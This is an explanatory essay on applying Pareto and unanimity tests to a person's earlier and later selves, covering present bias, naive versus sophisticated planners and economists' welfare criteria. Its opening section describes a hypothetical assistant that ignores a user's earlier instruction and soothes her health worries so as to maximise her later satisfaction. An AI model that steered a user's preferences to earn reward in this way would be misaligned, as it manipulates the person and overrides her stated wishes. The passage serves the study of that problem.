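# Pareto and Unanimity Tests Across a Person's Earlier and Later Selves

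## How a person's earlier and later selves come to disagree

A person's preferences change, sometimes over decades and sometimes within a day, and anyone who wants to serve those preferences has to decide which of them count. Economists encountered this problem when studying saving and self-control. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers face a sharper form of it, because an AI system that deals with someone every day can itself change what that person wants. One proposed answer treats the person's earlier and later selves as members of a group and applies a test that economists already use for groups, accepting a course of action only if each self would endorse it.

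*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order her fast food. In a harder version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about her diet. So it ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what happened, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might find it horrifying.

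A self is a person as they are at one time, with the preferences they then hold. Using this model doesn't require believing that Alice is several people. A policy is a rule that fixes what the AI system does in each situation, such as "refuse every order for fast food" or "order whatever Alice asked for last." A reward function assigns a number to each step the system might take, showing how good the person judges that step to be. If Alice gave her first instruction in January and her second in June, the same burger might score −5 by her January reward function and +5 by her June one. Steering means changing what a person prefers, whether on purpose or as a side effect, as the soothing assistant does.

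A baseline is the course of events that a policy is compared with. Often the baseline is that the AI system does nothing, in which case Alice would sort out her own dinners. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one counted self better off and none worse off, each by its own judgment. A policy is Pareto efficient if no further Pareto improvement is possible. The unanimity test is slightly more lenient than requiring a Pareto improvement, because a policy passes if every counted self judges it at least as good as the baseline. Inaction therefore always passes when it is the baseline.

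If Alice's January and June selves are the ones who count, a policy of refusing every burger fails. It suits January Alice but leaves June Alice worse off than she would be without the assistant, because she could have bought a burger herself. Soothing Alice's worries also fails, because it suits June Alice but appals January Alice. June Alice might never have held her view without the soothing, which suggests a problem in deciding which selves ought to count. Finding the same dinners at a lower price passes and is a Pareto improvement, because it leaves both selves better off.

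### Three reasons for a change of mind

June Alice may want the burger for quite different reasons, and a bare record of her two instructions does not reveal which.

Alice may have learned something. Suppose a new blood test came back clean and her doctor wrote that the diet had no purpose. Then the two instructions hardly conflict, because only the evidence has changed, and January Alice would also have ordered the burger if she had read the letter.

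Or she may have learned nothing and kept all her tastes, and want the burger because it is seven in the evening and she is hungry. If someone asks her the next morning about a dinner three months away, she picks the salad, just as she did in January. Economists call this present bias, meaning that a person gives extra weight to whatever happens now, whenever "now" is. George Ainslie, who has long studied such reversals, treats impulsiveness as a temporary preference for an option that is worse by the person's usual standards, without any new information about its value. Without that last condition, every sensible reaction to news would look like weakness of will.

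Alice's values may also have changed. In that case, June Alice knows everything January Alice knew, is not especially hungry, and also wants to eat burgers three months from now, but she cares less about health than she did. Carroll and colleagues adapt a purer case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even though he does not expect poetry to make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would find that he was averse to the life. Before the change, Derek wants the assistant to push him, but afterward he wishes that it had not, and no missing fact explains the disagreement.

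We can roughly sort these disagreements by cause. If the earlier self would have switched on hearing what the later self knows, the cause is information. If the later self switches back when the choice lies far in the future, the cause is present bias. If neither happens, the person has come to value different things. Real cases will be messier, because one cause can lead to another. If an assistant plays down Alice's medical risk, she forms a false belief, and years of eating accordingly may give her a real taste for the food that remains after somebody corrects the belief.

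In Carroll and colleagues' formal model, a person's "cognitive state" covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model is very general because it does not separate these influences. But a unanimity test built on it therefore gives a misinformed Alice the same vote as an Alice whose values have changed on reflection, unless the test's designer adds a rule to distinguish them.

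### Strotz's consumer and Pollak's correction

Economists have mostly studied the case of the hungry Alice, whose facts and tastes don't change. The classic treatment is Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz imagined a consumer who faces no risk and chooses the plan that seems best today for spending a fixed stock of wealth over some period. He concluded that a consumer free to reconsider would generally not keep to the plan, even if every expectation about future desires and means came true. Economists now call it time inconsistency when someone makes a plan and later wants to depart from it though nothing unforeseen has happened.

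The trouble comes from the way people discount the future, that is, from how much less a satisfaction weighs because it is not here yet. Strotz separated two reasons for giving a date a special weight. A person may care about champagne on 26 September because that day is her birthday, and this reason stays the same as the date approaches. She may also care about it more or less according to how far off it is, and this weight changes every day. Strotz put both into one expression for the value of a whole spending plan as the person sees it at the present date τ:

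Φ(τ) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

Here C(t) is what she spends at date t, u is the satisfaction she gets from it at that moment, and λ(t − τ) is the weight she puts on satisfaction at date t when the present is τ. As time passes, u stays the same and only λ shifts forward with the present.

A person's best plan spreads her wealth so that the last bit she spends adds the same weighted satisfaction at every date. A plan that meets this condition in 1956 still meets it in 1957 only if the relative weights of all later dates have stayed the same. Strotz proved that this happens in exactly one case, λ(t) = kᵗ, where the person discounts each further year at a constant rate. He called it the harmony case.

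Suppose someone gives satisfaction a weight of 1 if it comes this year, 0.8 if it comes next year and 0.64 if it comes the year after. In 1956 she values satisfaction in 1958 at 0.64/0.8 = 0.8 times satisfaction in 1957. In 1957 the ratio is 0.8/1, which is still 0.8, so she sticks to her plan. If the weights are instead 1, 0.5 and 0.4, the ratio is again 0.8 in 1956 but falls to 0.5 in 1957. She then spends money that she had meant to save, even though her utility function u has not changed and she has learned nothing new.

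Strotz saw nothing patently irrational in a person who is in an "intertemporal tussle with himself", so long as the person takes the tussle into account. Someone who fails to notice it keeps changing the plan and becomes a spendthrift. Someone who notices it can use precommitment, which means removing the later options, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The alternative is consistent planning, which means giving up the ideal plan and choosing the best plan that the person will carry out.

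Strotz's formula for that best plan turned out not to hold in general. In 1968 the economist Robert Pollak reworked the problem with a limited number of dates on which the consumer could reconsider. He solved it from the last date backwards, then let the number of dates grow without limit. For logarithmic utility, a standard form in which the value of an extra unit of spending is inversely proportional to how much one already spends, his answer differed from Strotz's. It matched the path of a naive consumer, who never foresees the change and keeps replanning. Pollak had introduced the naive consumer largely as a device for the proof, but the distinction between naive planners, who wrongly expect to follow their present plan, and sophisticated planners, who foresee that they will not and plan around it, has shaped the field ever since.

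A small example shows that the naive and sophisticated paths coincide under logarithmic utility. Suppose a person has 120 units of wealth to spend over three years, and gives the current year a weight of 1 and every later year a weight of ½. In year 1 she divides the wealth in proportion to the weights 1, ½ and ½, so she plans to spend 60, 30 and 30. She spends 60. In year 2 the remaining two years have weights 1 and ½, so she splits the remaining 60 into 40 and 20. The naive path is therefore 60, 40, 20. A sophisticated planner knows from the start that her year-2 self will spend two thirds of whatever she leaves. With logarithmic utility, this knowledge gives her no reason to leave more or less, because each later year gets a fixed fraction of the remainder, whatever its size. She also spends 60, 40 and 20.

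So the sophisticated planner spends just as the naive one does, and her year-1 self would still have preferred 60, 30, 30. An observer cannot detect this disagreement from her spending, because a person with fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1 on the three calendar years, who never changes her mind, also spends 60, 40 and 20. John Donaldson and Larry Selden proved the general version of this result in 1981, and *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls such a plan "effectively consistent." Orderly conduct is therefore not enough to show that a person's selves agree.

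### Planner and doer

Strotz recommended precommitment without giving a reason for siding with the earlier self. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) illustrated the problem with a man who prefers fish for dinner at three in the afternoon but meat by the evening. He shops at three and knows that his preference will change. On Strotz's reasoning he should buy fish to bind his evening self, but nothing in the example makes the afternoon preference better, so he might as well buy meat. Shefrin and Thaler concluded that precommitment is rational only if one judges the earlier preferences to be in some sense "right". It clearly makes sense, for example, for a man who knows he orders too much when he sits hungry in a restaurant full of good smells to phone in his order at three, because he himself regards his evening appetite as a bias.

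Thaler and Shefrin thought Strotz had implicitly made the same judgment when he trusted people to decide about saving that starts a couple of years from now, but not about saving that starts today. Their model puts this judgment inside the person, who resembles a small organisation with a planner who cares about the whole life and a series of doers, one for each period, who each care only about the present moment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the background paper for Thaler's Nobel memorial prize in economics, notes that Strotz's selves exist at different times, whereas the planner and the doer exist at once. Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, counts Thaler and Shefrin's 1981 version as the first economic model of this kind.

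Each period's doer controls spending in that period and always gets more satisfaction from spending more. All the doers draw on one lifetime budget. Without the planner's influence, the first doer borrows against all future income and spends everything, leaving nothing for the later doers. The planner can't control spending directly, but it has preferences over how all the doers fare and two instruments for influencing them.

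The planner can use rules to limit what the doer is able to do, for instance by buying an annuity that pays a fixed sum each year or by forbidding all borrowing. The planner can also reduce the doer's enjoyment of spending. Shefrin and Thaler represent this with a quantity θ, which the planner can raise for any period and which can be thought of as guilt. More guilt lowers both the doer's satisfaction at every level of spending and the extra satisfaction from each further unit, until at some point the doer no longer wants to spend more.

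Suppose a person has 100 to spend over two years, and a doer's satisfaction from spending c is ln c − θc, where θc is his guilt. With θ at zero, the first doer spends all 100. If the planner sets θ at 1/50 for the first year, the doer's satisfaction peaks at c = 50, so he chooses to spend that much. The guilt leaves him one unit less satisfied than he would be spending 50 without it. An account that releases 50 each year produces the same spending without the guilt. In the general model, the planner raises θ for a given period until the harm to that period's doer equals the gain to all the later ones.

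People still rely on guilt because rules from outside cost money to enforce and nobody can write down all the legitimate exceptions in advance. Shefrin and Thaler compared the situation with that of a bank owner who hires a loan officer. When the owner did the job himself, he used interviews as well as a scoring formula. Once he hands it to an employee with different interests, he may drop the interviews, even though the employee judges applicants just as well, because a formula leaves less room for carelessness or favours.

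They found the same mixture of devices in private life. Drinkers take Antabuse, a drug that makes them sick at once if they drink. A smoker bets a friend 200 dollars that she will not light another cigarette. Some college basketball players' professional contracts included a 10,000-dollar bonus for graduating, which moved part of a distant reward forward. Weight Watchers has its members weigh and record what they eat, and the record-keeping alone seems to help. Some students follow a rule of thumb against borrowing so strictly that they turn down subsidised loans they could have put in a savings account at a sure profit. In what Ainslie calls a "private side bet", a dieter treats eating one doughnut as ending the whole diet and so choosing a lifetime of doughnuts.

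The model also predicts that a compulsory pension will raise a household's total saving, because it creates savings without straining willpower. A fully rational household would cut its other saving to match. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites 2014 work by Raj Chetty and colleagues that found such an increase. This supports the idea that self-restraint takes effort, but it is much weaker evidence that people contain a planner, since a person who never gets round to adjusting her other savings would produce the same figures.

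The planner and the doer are parts of one person, not the person as they are at a particular time. This matters for any test that requires consent, because a doer cares only about the present moment and would refuse every sacrifice for the future, so a vote among doers would always end in deadlock. Strotz's selves do care about what happens at one another's dates, though unequally. Present bias is a precise form of that unequal care.

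### Present bias as a single number

Most economists now write present bias in a form that goes back to Edmund Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and that David Laibson brought into wide use in the 1990s. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, give the standard version. From the standpoint of period t, a person values a stream of satisfactions u as

U(t) = u(t) + β · [ δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + δ³·u(t+3) + … ]

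The factor δ measures ordinary patience and applies equally between any two neighbouring periods. The factor β, between 0 and 1, applies once to everything that is not happening now. When β = 1, the formula reduces to Strotz's harmony case. When β is below 1, the person discounts the whole future by the same extra proportion, and does so again in each new period.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999), which made the β-δ form of discounting standard in the study of procrastination, gives an example of the reversal. On 1 February, nearly everyone choosing between seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April and eight hours of it on 15 April picks the seven hours. On 1 April, most people would put it off. With δ set at 1 for simplicity, the person in February compares 7β with 8β, because both jobs lie in the future, and prefers the seven hours for any β. On 1 April the comparison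 is between 7 and 8β, so the person postpones the job if β is below 7/8.

In Alice's case, suppose a burger gives her 6 units of pleasure on the evening itself and does 8 units of harm to her health later, with β = ½ and δ = 1. Looking three months ahead, she counts 3 for the pleasure and 4 for the harm, and refuses. On the evening she counts 6 and 4, and orders. If instead she has come to care less about her health, so that the later harm counts as only 4 units, she compares 3 with 2 from a distance and 6 with 2 on the evening, and orders both times. A doctor's letter that halves the real harm gives the same figures. Present bias therefore shows up as a reversal between the distant and the near choice, while new information and new values can be told apart only by working out what Alice in January would have said about the letter.

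O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) argue, partly from a calculation, that any short-term impatience large enough to notice rules out constant discounting. If someone discounts at a constant rate and cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow, a day one year off has a weight of 0.99 to the power 365, or 0.026. She would then care about today some forty times as much as about a day next year, which nobody does. The inference is sound if people feel a noticeable pull towards today in their satisfactions, but observations are needed to show that they do.

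Early experiments gave weaker support for present bias than it seemed at the time. Thaler reported in 1981 that people choosing between hypothetical payoffs discounted the near future much more steeply than the distant future. But a person who can borrow and save should take whichever sum is worth more at the market interest rate, however impatient she is, so choices between sums paid at different dates reveal little about impatience. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger gathered better evidence by comparing money with real, tedious effort, and found present bias only for the effort. The question is not entirely settled, and Asheim (2008), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, notes that the economist Ariel Rubinstein contested the experimental case.

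O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn other researchers against attributing too much behaviour to present bias. People form habits, so what they enjoy today depends on what they consumed before, and they mispredict their own future tastes. Either can be mistaken for present bias. Someone who buys snacks in small, expensive packets may be trying to limit how much she eats later, or may wrongly believe each week that she will not want many. This ambiguity is a problem for an AI system that watches a user's behaviour, because a habit the system helped to form can look the same in the data as a craving that will be gone by morning.

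### A task and a treat

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) used two small examples to show how present bias affects people who foresee it and people who do not. In both, a person must do something exactly once within four weeks. Each week she either does it or waits. She cannot commit herself to a later week, and if she reaches week 4 without acting she must act then. O'Donoghue and Rabin set δ = 1, with β = ½ for the people with present bias and β = 1 for a consistent planner, included for comparison.

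Suppose a person has to write a report for work, and writing it means missing that Saturday's film. The film is mediocre in week 1, good in week 2 and great in week 3, and the one in week 4 stars Johnny Depp. Missing them costs 3, 5, 8 and 13 respectively. The benefit of the finished report is the same whenever she writes it, and it always comes later, so it has the same weight in every comparison and drops out. She therefore compares only the costs, counting this week's in full and later ones at half.

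The consistent planner compares 3, 5, 8 and 13 and writes the report in week 1.

In week 1, the naive planner compares a loss of 3 from writing the report now with a loss of 2.5 (half of 5) from writing it next week, so she waits, fully expecting to write it in week 2. In week 2, missing the good film counts as the full 5, while waiting until week 3 counts as 4 (half of 8), so she waits again. In week 3, she compares 8 now with 6.5 (half of 13) and waits once more. She then has to write the report in week 4 and miss the best film of the month, a loss of 13.

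The sophisticated planner reasons backward from the last week. She knows that in week 3 she would compare 8 with 6.5 and put the report off until week 4. So in week 2 she would compare writing it immediately, at a cost of 5, with writing it in week 4, which would count as 6.5, and she would write it immediately. In week 1, writing the report counts as 3 and leaving it until week 2 counts as 2.5, so she watches the mediocre film and writes the report in week 2.

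In the treat example, the same person has a coupon for one film and no money to see another. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and she gets the pleasure at once with no later cost. When she compares them, she counts this week's pleasure in full and later pleasures at half.

The consistent planner waits for the 13 in week 4. The naive planner also plans to wait, and for two weeks she does. She values the later 13 at half, or 6.5, which is more than the 3 available in week 1 or the 5 in week 2. In week 3 she can have 8 immediately, which is more than 6.5, so she uses the coupon on the great film.

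Foresight makes things worse here. The sophisticated planner knows that she would give in and take the 8 in week 3. In week 2, that 8 counts as only 4, so she would take the 5 instead. She knows this too in week 1, when the 5 counts as only 2.5, so she takes the 3 and spends her only coupon on the mediocre film.

| | Consistent planner (β = 1) | Sophisticated planner (β = ½) | Naive planner (β = ½) |
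|---|---|---|---|
| Task costing 3, 5, 8 or 13 | week 1 | week 2 | week 4 |
| Treat worth 3, 5, 8 or 13 | week 4 | week 1 | week 3 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that part of this pattern holds for any schedule of costs and rewards in their set-up. The naive planner never does an unpleasant task earlier than the consistent planner, and never takes a treat later. The sophisticated planner never acts later than the naive one, because she is rightly pessimistic about what will happen if she waits. Her pessimism saves her 8 units on the task but loses her 5 on the treat, and the four weekly selves would not all rank these outcomes alike. In week 1 of the treat example, she would commit to seeing a later film if she could, because at that point she values the film with Depp at 6.5 and the great film at 4, both more than the 3 she ends up with.

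Foresight can even make a present-biased person do an unpleasant task too soon. In a third example, she must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper earns 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the televised sport she would miss is worth 3, 8 and 13 on the three days. The consistent planner compares net values of 9, 10 and 5 and writes on Saturday. The sophisticated planner would also prefer Saturday, but she foresees that she would put the paper off when Saturday came. She would then halve the later reward, so writing at once would be worth 9 − 8 = 1, against half of 18 − 13, or 2.5, for Sunday. On Friday she therefore chooses between 6 − 3 = 3 for writing now and 2.5 for Sunday, and she writes on Friday, which an observer unaware of her reasoning might mistake for unusual diligence.

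Most people are probably somewhere between the naive and sophisticated types. They check into alcohol clinics and join Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for years paid no interest and that members used to keep money out of their own reach. These choices only make sense for someone who distrusts her later self. But they also promise hundreds of times to start the diet tomorrow, which a fully sophisticated person would not do. O'Donoghue and Rabin wrote in 2015 that clean data on the exact degree of naivety had proved hard to find.

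Small errors of self-knowledge can have large effects, as Asheim illustrates with a task that costs 1 now and brings 5 one stage later, where δ = ⅘ and β = ½. Doing the task at once is worth 1 to the person, delaying it by one stage is worth 1.2, and delaying it by two is worth 0.96. At every stage, she would therefore like to delay exactly once. Suppose she knows she has a present bias but underestimates it, believing that her β will be above ⅝ from the next stage on. She then wrongly predicts that she will do the task at the next stage, so she leaves it for now. At the next stage her β is still ½ and she makes the same prediction, so she keeps delaying and never does the task.

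Asheim found this jump to endless delay implausible and proposed another account of the error. In his account, a person thinks there is some chance, at each stage, that her present preferences will last into the next. If she thinks that chance is one half or more, she is certain to postpone. When her preferences don't last, she need not revise her estimate, because she had allowed for that possibility and can attribute each failure to bad luck.

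## The case in economics for requiring every self to agree

The person who has to write a report and miss a film disagrees with herself about when to do it, and none of her weekly selves is obviously the one to trust. An outsider could side with the self who plans ahead, because people judge more coolly from a distance, or with the self who is about to miss the film, because people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, set out both arguments and conclude that her choices alone can't show which is right. Asking her which of her choices should count doesn't help, because she would have to answer beforehand, and the dispute is about how much weight to give judgments made from a distance.

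The multi-self Pareto criterion counts a change as an improvement only if it makes at least one of the person's selves better off and none worse off, each by its own judgment. Economists who follow it therefore never put one self's judgment above another's.

Requiring every self to agree also avoids comparing utility between selves. To add up the satisfactions of the week-1 self and the week-3 self, an economist would need a common scale, and nobody knows whether a unit for one equals a unit for the other. The criterion uses only each self's ranking of the options. Multiplying all of the week-3 self's utilities by a hundred would change the total a great deal but leave her ranking the same.

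Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, calls the criterion "unobjectionable, if weak", and gives a case where a rule could still satisfy it. A person saves nothing in year 0 because she knows she would spend all the savings in year 1 and leave nothing for year 2. Her year-1 self might welcome a rule against spending all the savings, because then her year-0 self would save.

### A vote among the weekly selves

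O'Donoghue and Rabin's two film examples contain enough numbers to hold such a vote. The tallies below are calculated from their figures and do not appear in their paper. As before, each self counts this week's film in full and later ones at half. Suppose also that past weeks no longer matter to her. Each film is then worth the following to each self.

| Film missed or seen | Week-1 self | Week-2 self | Week-3 self | Week-4 self |
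|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Week 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Week 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Week 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |

These numbers are losses when she has to write the report, so each self wants a small one, and gains when she has a coupon to use, so each self wants a large one.

The naive planner writes her report in week 4. Every self would rather she had written it in week 1 or week 2, so both weeks pass the unanimity test. Week 3 fails because the week-3 self would lose 8 by writing then and counts the week-4 loss of 13 as only 6.5. Her objection is enough to fail week 3, even though writing then would spare the week-4 self the full loss of 13.

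The sophisticated planner writes the report in week 2, and her selves would not all agree to any other week. Moving the report to week 1 would spare the week-2 self a loss of 5, but the week-1 self would veto the move because her own loss would rise from 2.5 to 3. She would also veto weeks 3 and 4, because both are worse for her than week 2. The vote therefore helps the planner who misjudged her own behaviour but not the one who foresaw it.

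The results are reversed in the coupon example. The naive planner sees the great film in week 3. Moving to week 4 would please the other three selves, but the week-3 self vetoes it because she values the great film at 8 and the later film at only 6.5. The sophisticated planner uses her coupon on the mediocre film in week 1, and all four selves would rather she had waited for the Johnny Depp film in week 4. The week-1 self would get 6.5 instead of 3, and the others would get something instead of nothing. Moving from week 1 to week 3 would also pass, since three selves gain and the week-4 self doesn't care about a film she has already seen. Requiring unanimity rules out the mediocre film but can't choose between weeks 3 and 4, because the week-3 self prefers week 3 and the others prefer week 4.

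If the selves do care about the past, the zeros in the table become some fraction of the film's full value. Some selves who were indifferent now have a preference, but none of these verdicts changes, even if past films count in full. The vetoes all come from selves judging their own week or a later one, and the selves who approve have a strong enough preference that counting past films doesn't reverse it. A verdict changes only if a self minds a past loss more than a present one. For example, if the week-3 self counted last week's missed film at more than 1.3 times its value, she would no longer agree that week 2 was a better time for the report than week 4.

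### Bernheim and Rangel's P*

Bernheim and Rangel arrived at a closely related criterion without assuming that people contain several selves. They begin with what a person would choose in every situation that some theory of behaviour covers. Each situation consists of a menu of options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect her choice but that an outside judge shouldn't count as part of what she gets. Examples include the date on which she chooses and the way a waiter presents the dishes.

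They then define a relation, P*. Option x beats option y, written x P* y, if a person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and whatever the ancillary condition. Alice picks salad over a burger three months ahead and a burger over salad on the evening itself, so neither beats the other. If she never chooses a stale sandwich when either of them is available, on any date and from any menu, both beat the sandwich.

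P* has no cycles. If it did, it would be no use for giving advice, because an adviser could keep moving someone to a "better" option forever. Suppose that a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, and that all three were on one menu. She wouldn't choose b, because a is there, or c, because b is there, or a, because c is there. She would then choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she chooses something from every menu. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

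This holds even for someone whose choices between pairs go in a circle. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, a person picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, and picks a from all three. Because she has chosen a with c available, c does not beat a. So a beats b, b beats c, and a and c are unranked. The relation isn't transitive, but it still identifies a as the best option on the full menu.

They also prove that P* ranks as many pairs as any relation can without overruling one of the person's choices. If P* does not rank x above y, then in some situation she chose y while x was available. Any relation that ranks x above y would have to count that choice as a mistake.

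P* and the vote among selves give identical results if each ancillary condition brings out one "self", every self can face every menu, and each self consistently maximises her own utility function. In that case, x beats y exactly when every self strictly prefers x. Bernheim and Rangel apply this to work by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec on people whose choices shift when somebody draws their attention to an arbitrary number, but who choose consistently for any given number. We can treat each number as bringing out a different self and count the votes, without making any claim about what happens in the brain.

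Under present bias, P* can differ from a unanimous vote of the selves, because selves at different dates can't face the same menus. Alice in June can't choose what she ate in January. In the coupon example, all four weekly selves of the sophisticated planner would vote for the Depp film over the mediocre one. But she used her coupon on the mediocre film when she could still have saved it for the Depp film, so the Depp film does not beat it under P*. The vote counts each self's view of an outcome, while P* treats whatever the person ends up choosing as one choice by one person, even when she chose it only because she didn't trust herself to wait.

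Bernheim and Rangel consider a narrower version that counts only decisions the person settles all at once, not in stages. On that evidence, the Depp film does beat the mediocre one, because only the week-1 self could have made a single choice between them, and she would have chosen the Depp film.

### When the first self's plan suits everyone

Savings plans are harder to vote on than films because older selves have to judge decades they have already lived through. If each self ignores the past, as the literature usually assumes, some absurd plans are Pareto efficient. Someone could spend nothing until the last year of her life and then spend everything. Any other plan would make her last self worse off, so none would be a Pareto improvement. This holds even if she has no present bias. Bernheim and Rangel object that the assumption is also untestable. People cannot choose their past spending,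 so their choices do not reveal what they think of it.

They respond by asking which plans nobody could improve on, whatever the later selves think about the past. In an ordinary savings problem, the only such plan is the one the first self would commit to if she could. For any other plan, the later selves could have feelings about the past that would lead them all to side with the first self against it. The first self gets her way because economists don't know how the later selves feel about the past, not because she is wiser.

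That is an odd reason to let the first self decide, and critics have also called using her as the standard arbitrary on other grounds. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, tried to give the standard a better foundation by checking whether the later selves would agree. They simulated a naive planner who lives from 25 to 80, works for 40 years and then receives 40 per cent of her earlier income. She can save and borrow at 1 per cent interest and faces no uncertainty. She discounts the future hyperbolically, so she is most impatient over short delays. She replans at every moment and so saves less than she first intended.

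Every self in the simulation preferred the first self's plan to the path the person actually followed. Caliendo and Findley measured each self's gain as a share of the distance between the actual path and the path she would have chosen for her whole life. If the selves discounted the past as they did the future, the first self's plan closed between 23 and 100 per cent of that distance, depending on the self. The range was 30 to 100 per cent if past spending counted in full, and 6 to 100 per cent if it counted for nothing.

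This is compatible with Strotz's finding that later selves want to abandon the plan. At 45, a person who had saved as planned would want to spend more from then on. But if she could rewrite her whole life, past included, she would usually want to have saved even more than the plan required. Her actual savings are well below the plan, so moving to the plan takes her closer to what she wishes she had done. The vote therefore supports moving to the first self's plan but doesn't show that this plan is best, since many of the later selves would have preferred one with more saving. The result also comes from simulations of one set of incomes and one interest rate, though David Laibson had proved a similar result in 1996 for a person with an infinite life.

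Caliendo and Findley (2015) later examined sophisticated planners and found that agreement depends on the number of selves. In one of their examples, a tree bears one piece of fruit in every period but the last. The owner can eat each piece at once, unripe, for a value of 1, or wait one period and eat it ripe for a value of 2. After that it rots. With β at 0.4, ripe fruit next period is worth only 0.8 to her, so every self eats her fruit unripe. When she planted the tree, she would have preferred to let every piece ripen.

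With two periods there is one piece of fruit. Letting it ripen would give the period-1 self 0.8 instead of 1, so she vetoes the plan to wait. With three periods there are two pieces. Without the plan, the selves eat fruit worth 1, 1 and 0, and under it they eat fruit worth 0, 2 and 2. The period-1 self now votes for the plan, because it gives her 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 instead of 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. She still loses by waiting herself, but she gains more from making her successor wait too. The period-2 self gets 2.8 under the plan and at most 2 without it, even if she values her predecessor's fruit in full. The last self gets 2 instead of 0. All three agree, although the extra period has added another self whose agreement is needed.

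These payoffs imply that all the selves agree whenever β is larger than 1 divided by the number of periods. A person with β at 0.2 would need at least six periods. Caliendo and Findley explain the pattern by the power each self has. When there are few selves, each has a large effect, so the result may be close to what one of them wants. When there are many, the result is far from what any of them wants, so a change can suit them all.

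Their other example is a cake that neither spoils nor grows, eaten by a person with logarithmic utility. The table shows how many occasions for eating she needs for every self to prefer the first self's plan.

| Weight on past eating | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Same weight as the future | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| None | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

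Memory makes agreement harder here. Without the plan, the first slice is the largest, and a self who still enjoys remembering it has less reason to want equal slices. In the savings model, by contrast, the gains from the plan grew when the past had more weight.

The published version, Caliendo and Findley (2019), also covers investing in a project and putting off an unpleasant task. The thresholds are low enough to matter in practice, but they depend partly on how the economist models the problem. Dividing a decade of spending into five two-year periods may produce a veto where dividing it into months produces agreement.

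### Paying a self to agree

When a self vetoes a change, the others might be able to compensate her for agreeing. In the coupon example, the naive planner's week-3 self vetoes a move that would leave her 1.5 worse off and give the week-4 self 13. Two neighbours in that position would probably make a deal. Suppose the week-4 self could give up a pleasure worth 4 and pass it back to the week-3 self. The week-3 self would then get 4 now, plus half of the 9 her successor keeps, for a total of 8.5, more than the 8 she gets by refusing. The week-4 self would have 9 instead of nothing, and the two earlier selves would value the package at 6.5, compared with 4 otherwise. Every self would then agree to the change.

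The payment has to be larger than the loss of 1.5 because the week-3 self also cares about the week-4 self and dislikes taking things from her. Here it must be at least 3.

Rasmusen analyses such payments in a model of smoking with three selves. Each receives the same income and cannot borrow against the next one's. Smoking gives the middle self 1 unit of pleasure and does α units of harm to the last self, where α is more than 1. Suppose that α is 2, the interest rate is zero, and the middle self gives the last self's welfare a weight of 0.4. She smokes, because her pleasure of 1 outweighs the 0.8 she counts for the harm, and she would veto a ban. But she would accept a ban if the last self also paid her 1. The payment would make up for her lost pleasure, and she would count 0.4 for the last self's remaining gain of 1. The first self would benefit too.

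A ban with a suitable payment makes all three better off if α is more than 1 + r, where r is the interest rate. This condition doesn't depend on present bias. Even someone who never changes her plans can meet it, because an impatient but consistent self can harm a later self by more than she gains. A vote among selves that is adopted to protect people from weakness of will can therefore also justify interfering with people who have none.

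The last self can't send money to her earlier selves, so someone else has to make the transfer, such as a government that taxes people when they are older and subsidises them when they are younger. Rasmusen mentions a proposal by Jay Bhattacharya and Darius Lakdawalla for voluntary smoking licences. A licence would subject its buyer to high cigarette taxes later and entitle her to a lump sum large enough to leave the later self better off overall.

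Rasmusen mostly uses a looser standard, the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change meets it if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If a later self would pay 20,000 dollars to stop an indulgence that an earlier self values at 5,000, a ban passes even when no money changes hands. But without payment the earlier self is 5,000 dollars worse off and would still vote no, so the ban satisfies the multi-self Pareto criterion only if the later self actually compensates her.

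The bargain also depends on nobody being able to borrow. In Rasmusen's model, a first self who can borrow freely spends everything, which leaves the last self with nothing to offer. If the middle self already saves some of her income, money from the last self no longer tempts her, because she has divided her money so that another dollar is worth as much to her in the last self's hands as in her own. In both cases, a consistent person's selves have no deal to make. For a person with present bias, a deal may remain possible, but only if the first self pays for it and only for a narrow range of harms. So payments can win agreement mainly for people who would like to borrow and can't.

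### The options left unranked

An obvious objection to P* is that it leaves too many options unranked, and Bernheim and Rangel partly concede this. They consider a person with present bias and count every choice as evidence, including choices made in stages. Under P*, one spending plan then beats another only if it still looks better when its future satisfactions are multiplied by βδ for every period of delay, while the other plan's are multiplied by δ for every period and by β only once.

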